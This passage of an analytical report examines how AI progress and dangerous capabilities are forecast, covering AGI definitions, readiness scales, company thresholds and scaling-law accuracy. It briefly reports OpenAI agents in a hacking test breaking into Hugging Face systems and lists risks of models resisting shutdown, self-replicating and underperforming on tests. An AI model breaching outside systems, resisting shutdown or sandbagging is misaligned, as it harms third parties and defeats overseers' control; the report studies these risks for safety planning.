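| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | Business as usual |
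| Speed | Faster than people with text, slower at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Business as usual |
| Working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o 38.8% | Business as usual |
| Recall without invention | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of questions, Claude models to far fewer | Business as usual |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

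Continual learning means retaining new knowledge and changing behavior over weeks or months of use. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it doesn't learn from one session to the next. Keeping a lot of text in the model's context can imitate memory for a while, but Khoja and Hiscott consider this impractical over long periods.

Some of these judgments have better support than others. For recall, one company's models already made fewer errors than another's, which suggests that a known method existed. For hearing, a small company had done better than the largest ones, probably because it had made the problem a priority. The judgment about understanding the physical world has much weaker support. Models scored near chance, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that fundamental advances may be necessary. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve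 many abilities together. It is reasonable to hope that this ability will improve too, but a result near chance does not demonstrate a principle, and an assessor using Mankins's scale could defend a rating of level IV or V.

Khoja and Hiscott argue that the models' remaining weakness in reasoning came mostly from difficulty seeing the problem. On a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of each puzzle than when given the picture, and with text they beat most people. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles in another test, ARC-AGI, without changing their logic, the models did much worse. Visual ability was improving quickly. On the spatial test, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%.

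All of this evidence dates from 2025. A proper check against the models of late 2026 would mean running the original ten-part test on them. Without those results, "business as usual" remains a forecast for all seven abilities given that label, and the forecast is more doubtful for understanding the physical world.

Evidence from late 2025 suggested that continual learning had many proposed solutions but no agreed one. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that "lots of ideas" close to existing ones could perhaps work, such as updating a model's parameters while it is in use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that companies were paying to train models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this effort would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if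 they could not, AGI was not imminent. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a company might expect the breakthrough in two years and still want a product that can use spreadsheets today.

The forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's article implies at least an 80% chance of substantial progress on continual learning by the end of 2030, which limits how hard they can think the problem is. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The score weights ten abilities equally, so a model that scores zero on one can reach at most 90%. To exceed 95%, it needs more than half marks on every ability, including continual learning. When the article was later reposted, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast.

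That is the chance Mankins gives for level III, far above the 10% to 20% for a problem that needs a breakthrough. The figures are compatible if several laboratories are trying. Eight independent efforts, each with a 20% chance, would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But AI companies hire each other's staff and read many of the same papers, so their attempts are unlikely to be independent.

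The 95% threshold also avoids some of the trouble with averages, since a lower threshold, such as 85%, would let a model qualify with no long-term memory. Equal weights are still debatable, because an ability that matters for AGI may not matter for a particular danger. An AI agent that forgets everything after a session can still break into a network during one, or save notes to a file and continue the next day. A safety planner who waited for continual learning might therefore be waiting for an ability that an attacker does not need.

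### Whether general AI is an engineering matter

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Taken literally, this means AGI was already a defined engineering problem. That seems to conflict with Khoja and Hiscott's judgment nine months later that one essential ability still needed a breakthrough, unless Altman had an easier goal in mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a company might think it could build such systems without building every human ability.

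Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, took nearly the opposite position. He said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when companies could improve models by making them larger, and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He thought a system that learns as well as a person might take 5 to 20 years.

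Sutskever had long been concerned about reliability. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, reports that in 2023 he called it possibly the hardest challenge for this kind of AI. The post also lists generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those in training. GPT-5's invented answers give some support to his concern about reliability. But Claude models made far fewer of these errors, which suggests that careful engineering can solve at least part of the problem.

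Another forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, discusses Hassabis's account of the missing abilities. Its author got the impression that Hassabis was not sure he knew the full list. If so, the problem fails the test of bounded unknowns, because a team can't set a range for something it hasn't identified.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI claims, object to AGI as a goal more than to the route toward it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that reaching AGI, however anyone defines it, would not mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. It adds that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center with which both are affiliated, says they expect AI's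 effects to depend on its gradual spread.

Their argument is strongest for economic effects, because companies have to reorganize before they can benefit from a new tool. It is weaker for some dangerous capabilities. A network intrusion needs only one capable system and one person willing to use it, so slow adoption by everyone else offers little protection. But their objection does support assessing specific capabilities rather than AGI.

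Whether AGI has been achieved depends heavily on how it is defined. *PONTIFEX*, a newsletter, describes an interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", then added that many people use such a product for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". A brief success would meet this definition, though few people would call it running a company.

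### What the speakers had to gain

Popovich warns that readiness scores tend to be too high in sales material and too low in funding requests. People who talk about AGI are divided in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI was selling its models and raising tens of billions of dollars, so it benefited if investors thought the route to AGI was known. Nvidia sells the chips that such a route would require. Safe Superintelligence had raised much less than its largest rivals, and its case to investors was stronger if new ideas mattered more than the biggest computers.

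OpenAI had a further interest in the definition of AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a personal newsletter, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft originally let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. The companies removed that clause in April 2026 and set a fixed date in 2032. The term therefore still mattered under the contract in January 2025, although saying that one knows how to build AGI is different from declaring that it has been built.

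The others had smaller stakes. Khoja and Hiscott cite unpublished tests from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose warnings seem more urgent if AGI is near. Narayanan and Kapoor sell no models, but they had published a skeptical book and would lose some credibility if AGI arrived suddenly.

All of these speakers know the subject well, and having a motive does not make their statements false. Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Hassabis, for example, heads a company that sells AI, and he gave customers a reason to wait when he described missing abilities. Altman's claim would have carried more weight with a list of the remaining steps, the cost of each and the result that would show it had failed. A builder with a defined engineering problem should be able to provide such a list, at least in confidence.

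### Checking the judgments afterward

Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Khoja's 80% for 2030 will score 0.04 if the model appears in time and 0.64 if it does not. His 50% for 2028 will score 0.25 either way, so that score alone can't show whether his judgment was good. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years will take until 2045 to check fully.

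Altman's statement is harder to score. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2030, he can say that he knew how all along, and critics can say that the company discovered the crucial method in 2028. His suggestion in the same post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 is more specific because it has a date, but whether it came true still depends on what joining the workforce means. Many people were using agents by the end of that year, but few agents had replaced an employee.

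The sorting of abilities has a similar weakness. Suppose a company solves continual learning in 2027. Khoja and Hiscott could call the new method a standard breakthrough, while someone else could call it a modest extension of published work, since successful ideas often look routine in retrospect. To prevent such disputes, the people sorting the abilities could define each category in advance. For instance, they might call an advance routine if existing methods achieve it with more data and computing, and at least two companies get there independently within six months.

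Scoring many judgments is more informative than scoring one. If Mankins's odds are right, about 16 of every 20 projects at level III should succeed, and about 10 of every 20 at level IV. Either count would usually vary by only about two by chance, so a few dozen completed projects could show whether assessors can tell the levels apart. Judging the difficulty of AGI as a whole gives only one case to score, but judging eight missing abilities separately gives eight, and judging narrower capabilities would give many more.

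## Readiness scales and danger thresholds written for AI

Since 2020, engineers have written several AI versions of the readiness scale, which helps organizations decide whether a product works well enough to use. AI companies have separately drawn up capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm and its developer should have specified safeguards in place.

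### Readiness scales for AI products

*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) proposed ten levels for machine learning, numbered 0 to 9. At level 0, researchers set out an idea and its mathematics. They run small experiments at level 1 and try the model on simulated or substitute data at level 2. Engineers rewrite the research code at level 3, and the team first shows the technology working in a real scenario at level 4. At level 5, the research group hands the technology over to people building a product. Levels 6 to 8 cover product-quality code, integration with other systems and final tests, and level 9 is monitored use.

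Each level ends with a review. The research leader alone decides at level 0, but by level 8 a panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Reviewers either pass the technology or list the tasks that remain.

Lavin and Renard expect projects to move back to earlier levels as well as forward. In their example, a team developed an optimization algorithm and applied it to the angles of solar panels. After the product reached level 9, the team returned some features to level 6 and some research ideas to level 3 in response to user feedback. Lavin and colleagues later named these planned returns "switchbacks". Switchbacks suit AI because a new setting can expose an assumption that earlier tests missed, as reactor-made plutonium did at Los Alamos.

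A team that adopts an existing model starts at level 4, because someone else has done the early research. An attacker who adapts a published model for hacking would also start there, so a planner watching for that attacker's early experiments would see none.

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, working for the European Commission's AI Watch project, kept the usual nine readiness levels and added a second axis for generality. On their charts, a robot that vacuums floors can be at level 9 while one that cleans any room in any house is still at a research level. A readiness score therefore means little until the assessor specifies how broad the ability must be. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the charts showed that only narrow applications reached high readiness. That finding is weaker now that many millions of people use chat assistants for a wide range of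 tasks, but the advice to specify breadth first still holds.

RAIL itself is a program that reads a description of an AI project and assigns a level. One language model judges how realistic the project's tests were. Six others each look for one kind of weakness: an unclear goal, missing data, poor data, legal problems with the data, missing expert knowledge, or a poorly tested learning method. A weakness limits the project to level 6 or level 4, depending on how serious it is. Ordinary code then computes

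level = min(level shown by the tests, the six limits, 7 if the field is regulated and the product uncertified).

A last model reviews the result and may lower it but never raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tried RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research center. They compared it with a single language model that used three different sets of definitions:

| Definitions | Who scored | Average level | Range |
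|---|---|---|---|
| Original readiness levels | One model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Martínez-Plumed's AI version | One model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| RAIL's own scale | One model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL's own scale | Panel of models | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using Martínez-Plumed's definitions, the single model rated six theses at level 7, which means a prototype working in its real setting. One of these theses had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The panel was stricter. It lowered the score of a thesis on detecting tomatoes from 5 to 4 after finding an admission that the real test images were unbalanced between categories, which the single model had missed when using the same scale. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with about 22 for the single model.

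No expert scored the theses, so the test can't show which set of levels was right. But with the same model and the same ten documents, changing the wording of the definitions from the original to the AI version moved two theses by three levels. Vasquez and colleagues also describe an earlier assistant that other researchers compared with experts on eight prototypes. It matched the experts exactly on four and came within one level on three more, close to Kamp and Malalla's results for weapon programs.

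All three scales measure whether a product is fit to deploy, and some of their rules would hide a danger. RAIL limits a project to level 4 if it is unclear whether the developers may legally use their data, so a criminal's hacking agent trained on stolen data could never score higher, however well it worked. RAIL also requires arrangements for monitoring and maintenance at level 9. A readiness scale for national security, by Browne and colleagues, sets minimum requirements for alignment and governance, and a commercially mature system can fall from level 9 to level 1 on it. This helps an army decide what to buy. But an agent that can break into networks and ignores its operator would score low because nobody can control it, which is part of what makes it dangerous.

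RAIL also settles doubtful cases downward, which would make a safety planner's warnings late.

### Readiness concepts that fail for frontier models

A readiness assessment starts with a list of critical technologies, but a frontier model has no separate component for a dangerous ability. It uses the same parameters to repair a program and to attack one, so an assessor can't score the hacking part at level 4 and follow its progress to level 6. The rule that a system is no more mature than its weakest part is also hard to apply, because the model has few separate parts to compare. The rule is more useful for an AI agent, whose model, scaffolding and tools are separate, though most of the tools are ordinary software that already works.

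The levels are also based on the assumption that developers choose a goal and then work toward it. But developers of frontier models often learn what a model can do only by testing it after some or all of its training. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its highest level of hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra. The evidence came from expert assessments and from tests over "the past few days". When a model is tested this late, its first recorded score may already be high, with no scores recorded at lower levels. Scores for earlier models can fill part of the gap if assessors treat a series of models as one technology.

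An AI system can pass through the last levels of the scale in weeks, because a company can replace the model behind a service for all its users at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning, but the company limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

AI systems can also cause harm before release. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved. The agents would still have counted as being in laboratory testing on a readiness scale, even though they had already operated in the real world.

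Engineers working on autonomous spacecraft met some of these difficulties earlier. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why ordinary readiness levels suit autonomy poorly. Assessors have to judge decisions made in a wide, poorly defined range of circumstances, which is harder than tracking a part's weight or power use. People also hand authority to an autonomous system, so its readiness depends on whether they can trust it. Finally, nobody can fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground, and a mistake in orbit could cause a chain of collisions.

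Hobbs and colleagues respond by scoring trust separately from readiness. A trust score would be less useful to a safety planner, because an attacker may be content with a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Realistic testing is just as much a problem for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators can't attack a working power grid to find out whether a model can.

One part of the method, recording how realistic each demonstration was, does transfer well. For network intrusion, the steps might be written questions about hacking, isolated exercises, a simulated network with no defenders, and finally a realistic copy of a defended network. Each score would apply only to one combination of model, tools, computing budget and target.

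### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

Company thresholds start from the harm and ask little about the technology's history. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. "Critical" means that a model could create a new kind of danger with no precedent, and the safeguards must cover development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, has four thresholds, three of which overlap with OpenAI's:

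| Area | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without people | One threshold for helping people with basic training make a weapon, and one for replacing the rare experts whom a new weapon would need |
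| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Fully automates AI research | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

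Anthropic's other threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Google uses "critical capability levels". When Google DeepMind introduced them in 2024, it said it would study how a model could cause severe harm and identify the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to that harm.

These definitions are fairly concrete, and two competent assessors could often agree on a clear case. Borderline cases are harder because assessors have to decide how much help is "meaningful" and which targets are "reasonably hardened", much as NASA's assessors have to decide which environment is relevant.

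The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and two of them changed how it defines the threshold for automated research. Since April, "doubling" the pace of progress has meant making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing and better algorithms normally improve models by a factor of 9 in a year, the doubled rate is a factor of 81 (9²). In July the company added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

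A planner following automated research would want to know about that hidden contribution from AI, because the pace could jump if the other factors stopped slowing progress. Anthropic leaves it out because those factors might well keep slowing progress, in which case the trend would stay steady.

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 definitions when it assessed Astra in September 2026. It had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the framework containing them would change to cover training more fully. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could cross a threshold in one but not the other.

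### When OpenAI begins to track a risk

OpenAI has a rule that resembles a test for when a danger is ready for engineering. It sorts risks into "research categories", which its staff are still trying to understand, and "tracked categories", which they measure for every major release. A risk belongs in a tracked category if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path by which the AI ability could cause severe harm.
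2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

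In April 2025, OpenAI's research categories included a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to underperform deliberately in tests. OpenAI moved AI self-improvement into a tracked category but kept self-replication as a research category because its account of how self-replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough.

The first two criteria have something in common with the tests for a defined engineering problem. A measurable risk needs a goal that observers can recognize, and a plausible risk needs a path from the ability to the harm. But none of the criteria requires anyone to know how to build the ability, what it would cost, or whether more money would speed up the work. The rule measures how mature the evaluators' understanding of the danger is.

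That understanding can be well ahead of the technology or well behind it. OpenAI began tracking fully automated AI research when, by its own account, it had no model at the Critical level in any area. Building a nuclear weapon has been a solved engineering problem for governments since the 1940s, yet OpenAI moved nuclear risks into a research category, explaining that outsiders cannot fully study weapons development without classified information.

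A change of category still shows outsiders that OpenAI's staff think they can describe the danger and test for it, and it commits them to doing so. To detect when a dangerous capability moves from research to engineering, OpenAI would need one more criterion, such as whether a competent team could write a plan, with cost estimates, for developing it.

### Tripwires and precursory capabilities

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how such thresholds work in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain ability, called a tripwire, and to delay the model if those protections are not in place. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon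 of mass destruction.

The conditional form lets people agree on a response without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who thinks such a model is 20 years away can accept the same commitment as someone who expects it next year. But a tripwire goes off when the ability arrives, and the protections should be ready by then, so the commitment needs an earlier signal to start work on them.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, proposed dividing each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities" and placing these in zones according to how close they are to the final danger. Companies would report these capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them. Information security would tighten as a model moved through the zones.

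Testing the components of a task can give earlier warning than testing the whole task. Suppose an attack has eight steps, and a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p* and can't retry. It completes the attack with probability *p*⁸. At 70% per step, it succeeds in about 6% of attempts, and evaluators might record a near-total failure. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 43%. Steady improvement on the steps would therefore look like a sudden leap in a test of the whole attack.

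Retries and alternative routes would make the real relationship less steep. Precursors also share a weakness with any list of critical technologies, because assessors have to know the parts in advance. A model might reach the final ability by a route that nobody divided into steps, or all the steps might improve together in one training run. Then testing the components would give no more warning than testing the complete attack.

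### Company thresholds and defense gates

A capability threshold works like a decision gate, but the company passing through it also runs it:

| | Pentagon gate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | An expert team, from outside the program for major decisions | Staff report to a group of company leaders | Company experts |
| What counts as evidence | A demonstration in a relevant environment | Automated tests with preset scores, deeper studies, overall judgment | A reasoned case, with no fixed list of tests |
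| Who decides | The official in charge of the program's approval | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Who can make an exception | That official, for national security, with a written explanation to Congress | Company leadership | The same two people, or the board and a trust if the case depends on competitors' risks |

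The Pentagon's column combines US law with GAO's recommendations, which programs do not always follow. Even so, the people who review a weapon are supposed to be independent of those who want to build it.

OpenAI may bring in outside testers, and it planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra. But OpenAI itself made the final judgments that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, asks for one. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

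The staff who do the scoring also depend on the company. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

Outsiders know less about a company's evidence than about its thresholds. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 framework gives almost no detail about the particular tests OpenAI will run. The framework also doesn't specify a response to Critical abilities beyond halting development until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and continued smaller runs under stricter controls.

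Companies can also change the rule itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Its 2025 framework dropped the medium category and allows the release of a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. The practical change may be smaller than it seems, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic's change went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself.

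Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Under a similar provision, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, and it stays more protective than the competitor. These provisions change the response to a capability score without changing the score, so a planner can't assume that crossing a threshold will trigger the response specified for it.

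State laws make some of this process public. According to *The Paypers*, a trade publication, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require published frameworks and incident reports from January 2027, and annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

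### Approach or arrival

Most thresholds describe an ability that a model already has. OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement makes the timing unusually clear because it has both a "leading" and a "lagging" indicator. Even the leading indicator requires an extraordinary ability, since the AI agent must do research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so no one could confirm it until the acceleration had been under way for months.

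Anthropic once tried to measure the distance to a threshold directly. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of 6 in "effective compute" below the danger. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. At the illustrative rate of a factor of 9 a year, the notice would be

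12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 10 months.

At the time, Anthropic tested every three months, so in the worst case it would discover the problem with about seven months left. At the doubled pace of 81 a year, the whole buffer would last less than five months.

Anthropic abandoned the fixed buffer in October 2024. It explained that it could not confidently predict the distance between its models and the threshold with its techniques, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. This is a serious difficulty for scoring readiness in advance, because a company with full access to its own models could not tell how far they were from a threshold it had set.

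Anthropic instead began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. A safety planner would want this burden of proof because it makes doubt a reason to prepare. OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and more than three weeks later it concluded that the model had. But such a rule becomes less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and said the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Later versions of its policy have no separate threshold at that level, although Anthropic notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

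A lower threshold can also warn that a higher one is approaching. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High in self-improvement, the company should have made significant progress on the protections it will need at Critical. Google's alert thresholds have a similar purpose. The amount of warning depends on the time between levels, which was short for hacking at OpenAI. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and could not rule out Critical in August. To be ready by August, a safeguard that took 20 months to build, as Anthropic's biological protections did, would have had to be started more than a year before that first High model was released.

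## Accurate forecasts as a test of predictable engineering

Anthropic gave up its fixed safety buffer because it could not predict how far its models were from a threshold. A team that understands its work well can usually make that kind of prediction, so its past forecasts are another test of whether its research has become predictable engineering. The research passes if results repeatedly fall within the forecasts' stated error bounds. Assessors can usually agree on whether a forecast was correct, even if they disagree about what "demonstrated" means.

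The error bounds matter as much as the forecast. Someone who predicts that a capability will arrive between next month and 2090 will probably be right, but the range is too wide to help anyone plan. A useful range is narrow enough to affect a decision, and it holds about as often as the forecaster claims. One success is weak evidence for that claim. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges that should each hold 80% of the time. If the claim is true, five in a row will all hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the ranges really hold only half the time, five in a row will all hold about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Five successes in a row therefore favor the 80% claim over the 50% alternative by roughly ten to one.

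### How predictable other technologies have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well a simple method would have forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of each cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock. A bad year raises the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate and costs don't return to an earlier trend line.

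To forecast τ years ahead, the method adds μτ to the latest value. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the typical error is about

*K* × √(τ + τ² ÷ *m*).

The τ under the root comes from future shocks, and τ² ÷ *m* comes from error in estimating the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back.

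Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts as if from each past year, using only the five most recent yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual one well.

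Their example is the price of solar panels. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years, the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15.

If the shocks were independent, the typical error would be 0.15 × √(17 + 17² ÷ 33), or about 0.76. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 in price. The price has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and about a 5% chance of being no lower than in 2013.

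A safety planner usually needs to know when a technology will reach a given level, rather than its level on a given date. At 10% improvement a year, an error of 1.03 equals about ten years of progress, so even a well-tested method can give a vague date. Faster progress does not necessarily make the date more precise. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, typically about three-quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant.

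A more elaborate method may not make forecasts much more accurate. Some forecasters predict cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The results somewhat overstate how well forecasters would have done. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also acknowledge that it is hard to find a unit that means the same thing in every decade, as a kilowatt-hour does and a television does not. AI abilities have no natural unit, so the choice of what to measure largely determines whether progress looks predictable.

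### Training loss

The most predictable quantity in AI is training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Researchers can fit a curve to small training runs and use it to forecast a large one. One common form is

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the amount of computing and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. The constants *a* and *b* also come from the small runs. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much computing would remove about 11% of the loss above *c*.

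OpenAI used a curve of this form for GPT-4. Shortly after the training run began, the company forecast the final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing. The forecast was very close, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems, but it cautioned in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, earlier models had done worse as they became larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

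Planners need to know which abilities come with a given loss, because a low loss is not dangerous in itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's design. But AI companies often change their data, and the link can then fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two collections of training text in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). The collection that seemed to produce the better model for a given loss varied with the task and with the text used to measure the loss. In one case, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the result.

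### Benchmark scores and sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Small models scored near chance on some tasks, while models above a certain size did much better. If dangerous abilities behave this way, tests on smaller models will give no warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the eight-step network attack described earlier. If a test of long arithmetic gives credit for each correct digit, the same models' scores may rise steadily.

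Changing the score has not settled the dispute. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites later studies in which better measures removed only some of the irregularity, and Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps have remained "stubbornly emergent".

A smoother score is useful as a warning, but it doesn't mean the danger grows smoothly, because an attack that fails at the last step usually does little harm. Using success rates on individual steps to forecast the success of a whole attack also magnifies errors. If evaluators forecast that the next model will succeed at each of eight independent steps 90% of the time, give or take three percentage points, their forecast for the whole attack ranges from 33% to 56%.

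Lourie and colleagues measured how common irregular progress is. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models and plotted performance on each against training loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth improvement that a forecaster could extrapolate. On the other 28, performance jumped, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or fell as models improved.

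Some patterns also changed between research groups. On one test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. The groups used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. A forecast that works in one laboratory may therefore fail in another that appears to be doing the same thing.

The 39% figure isn't a success rate for forecasts of frontier models. One of the two groups used models of at most a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a task can be hard to extrapolate even when models are clearly getting better at it. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make these forecasts routine. The study that first collected the 46 tasks concluded that language models "scale reliably", partly because it forecast an average over many tasks. Averages are easier to predict, as with the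 NASA programs, but a planner worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now get many new abilities from reinforcement learning, for which they have had forecasting methods for a much shorter time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out whether small runs could predict large ones. They fitted this curve to the share of problems that a model solved:

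*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)^*B*)

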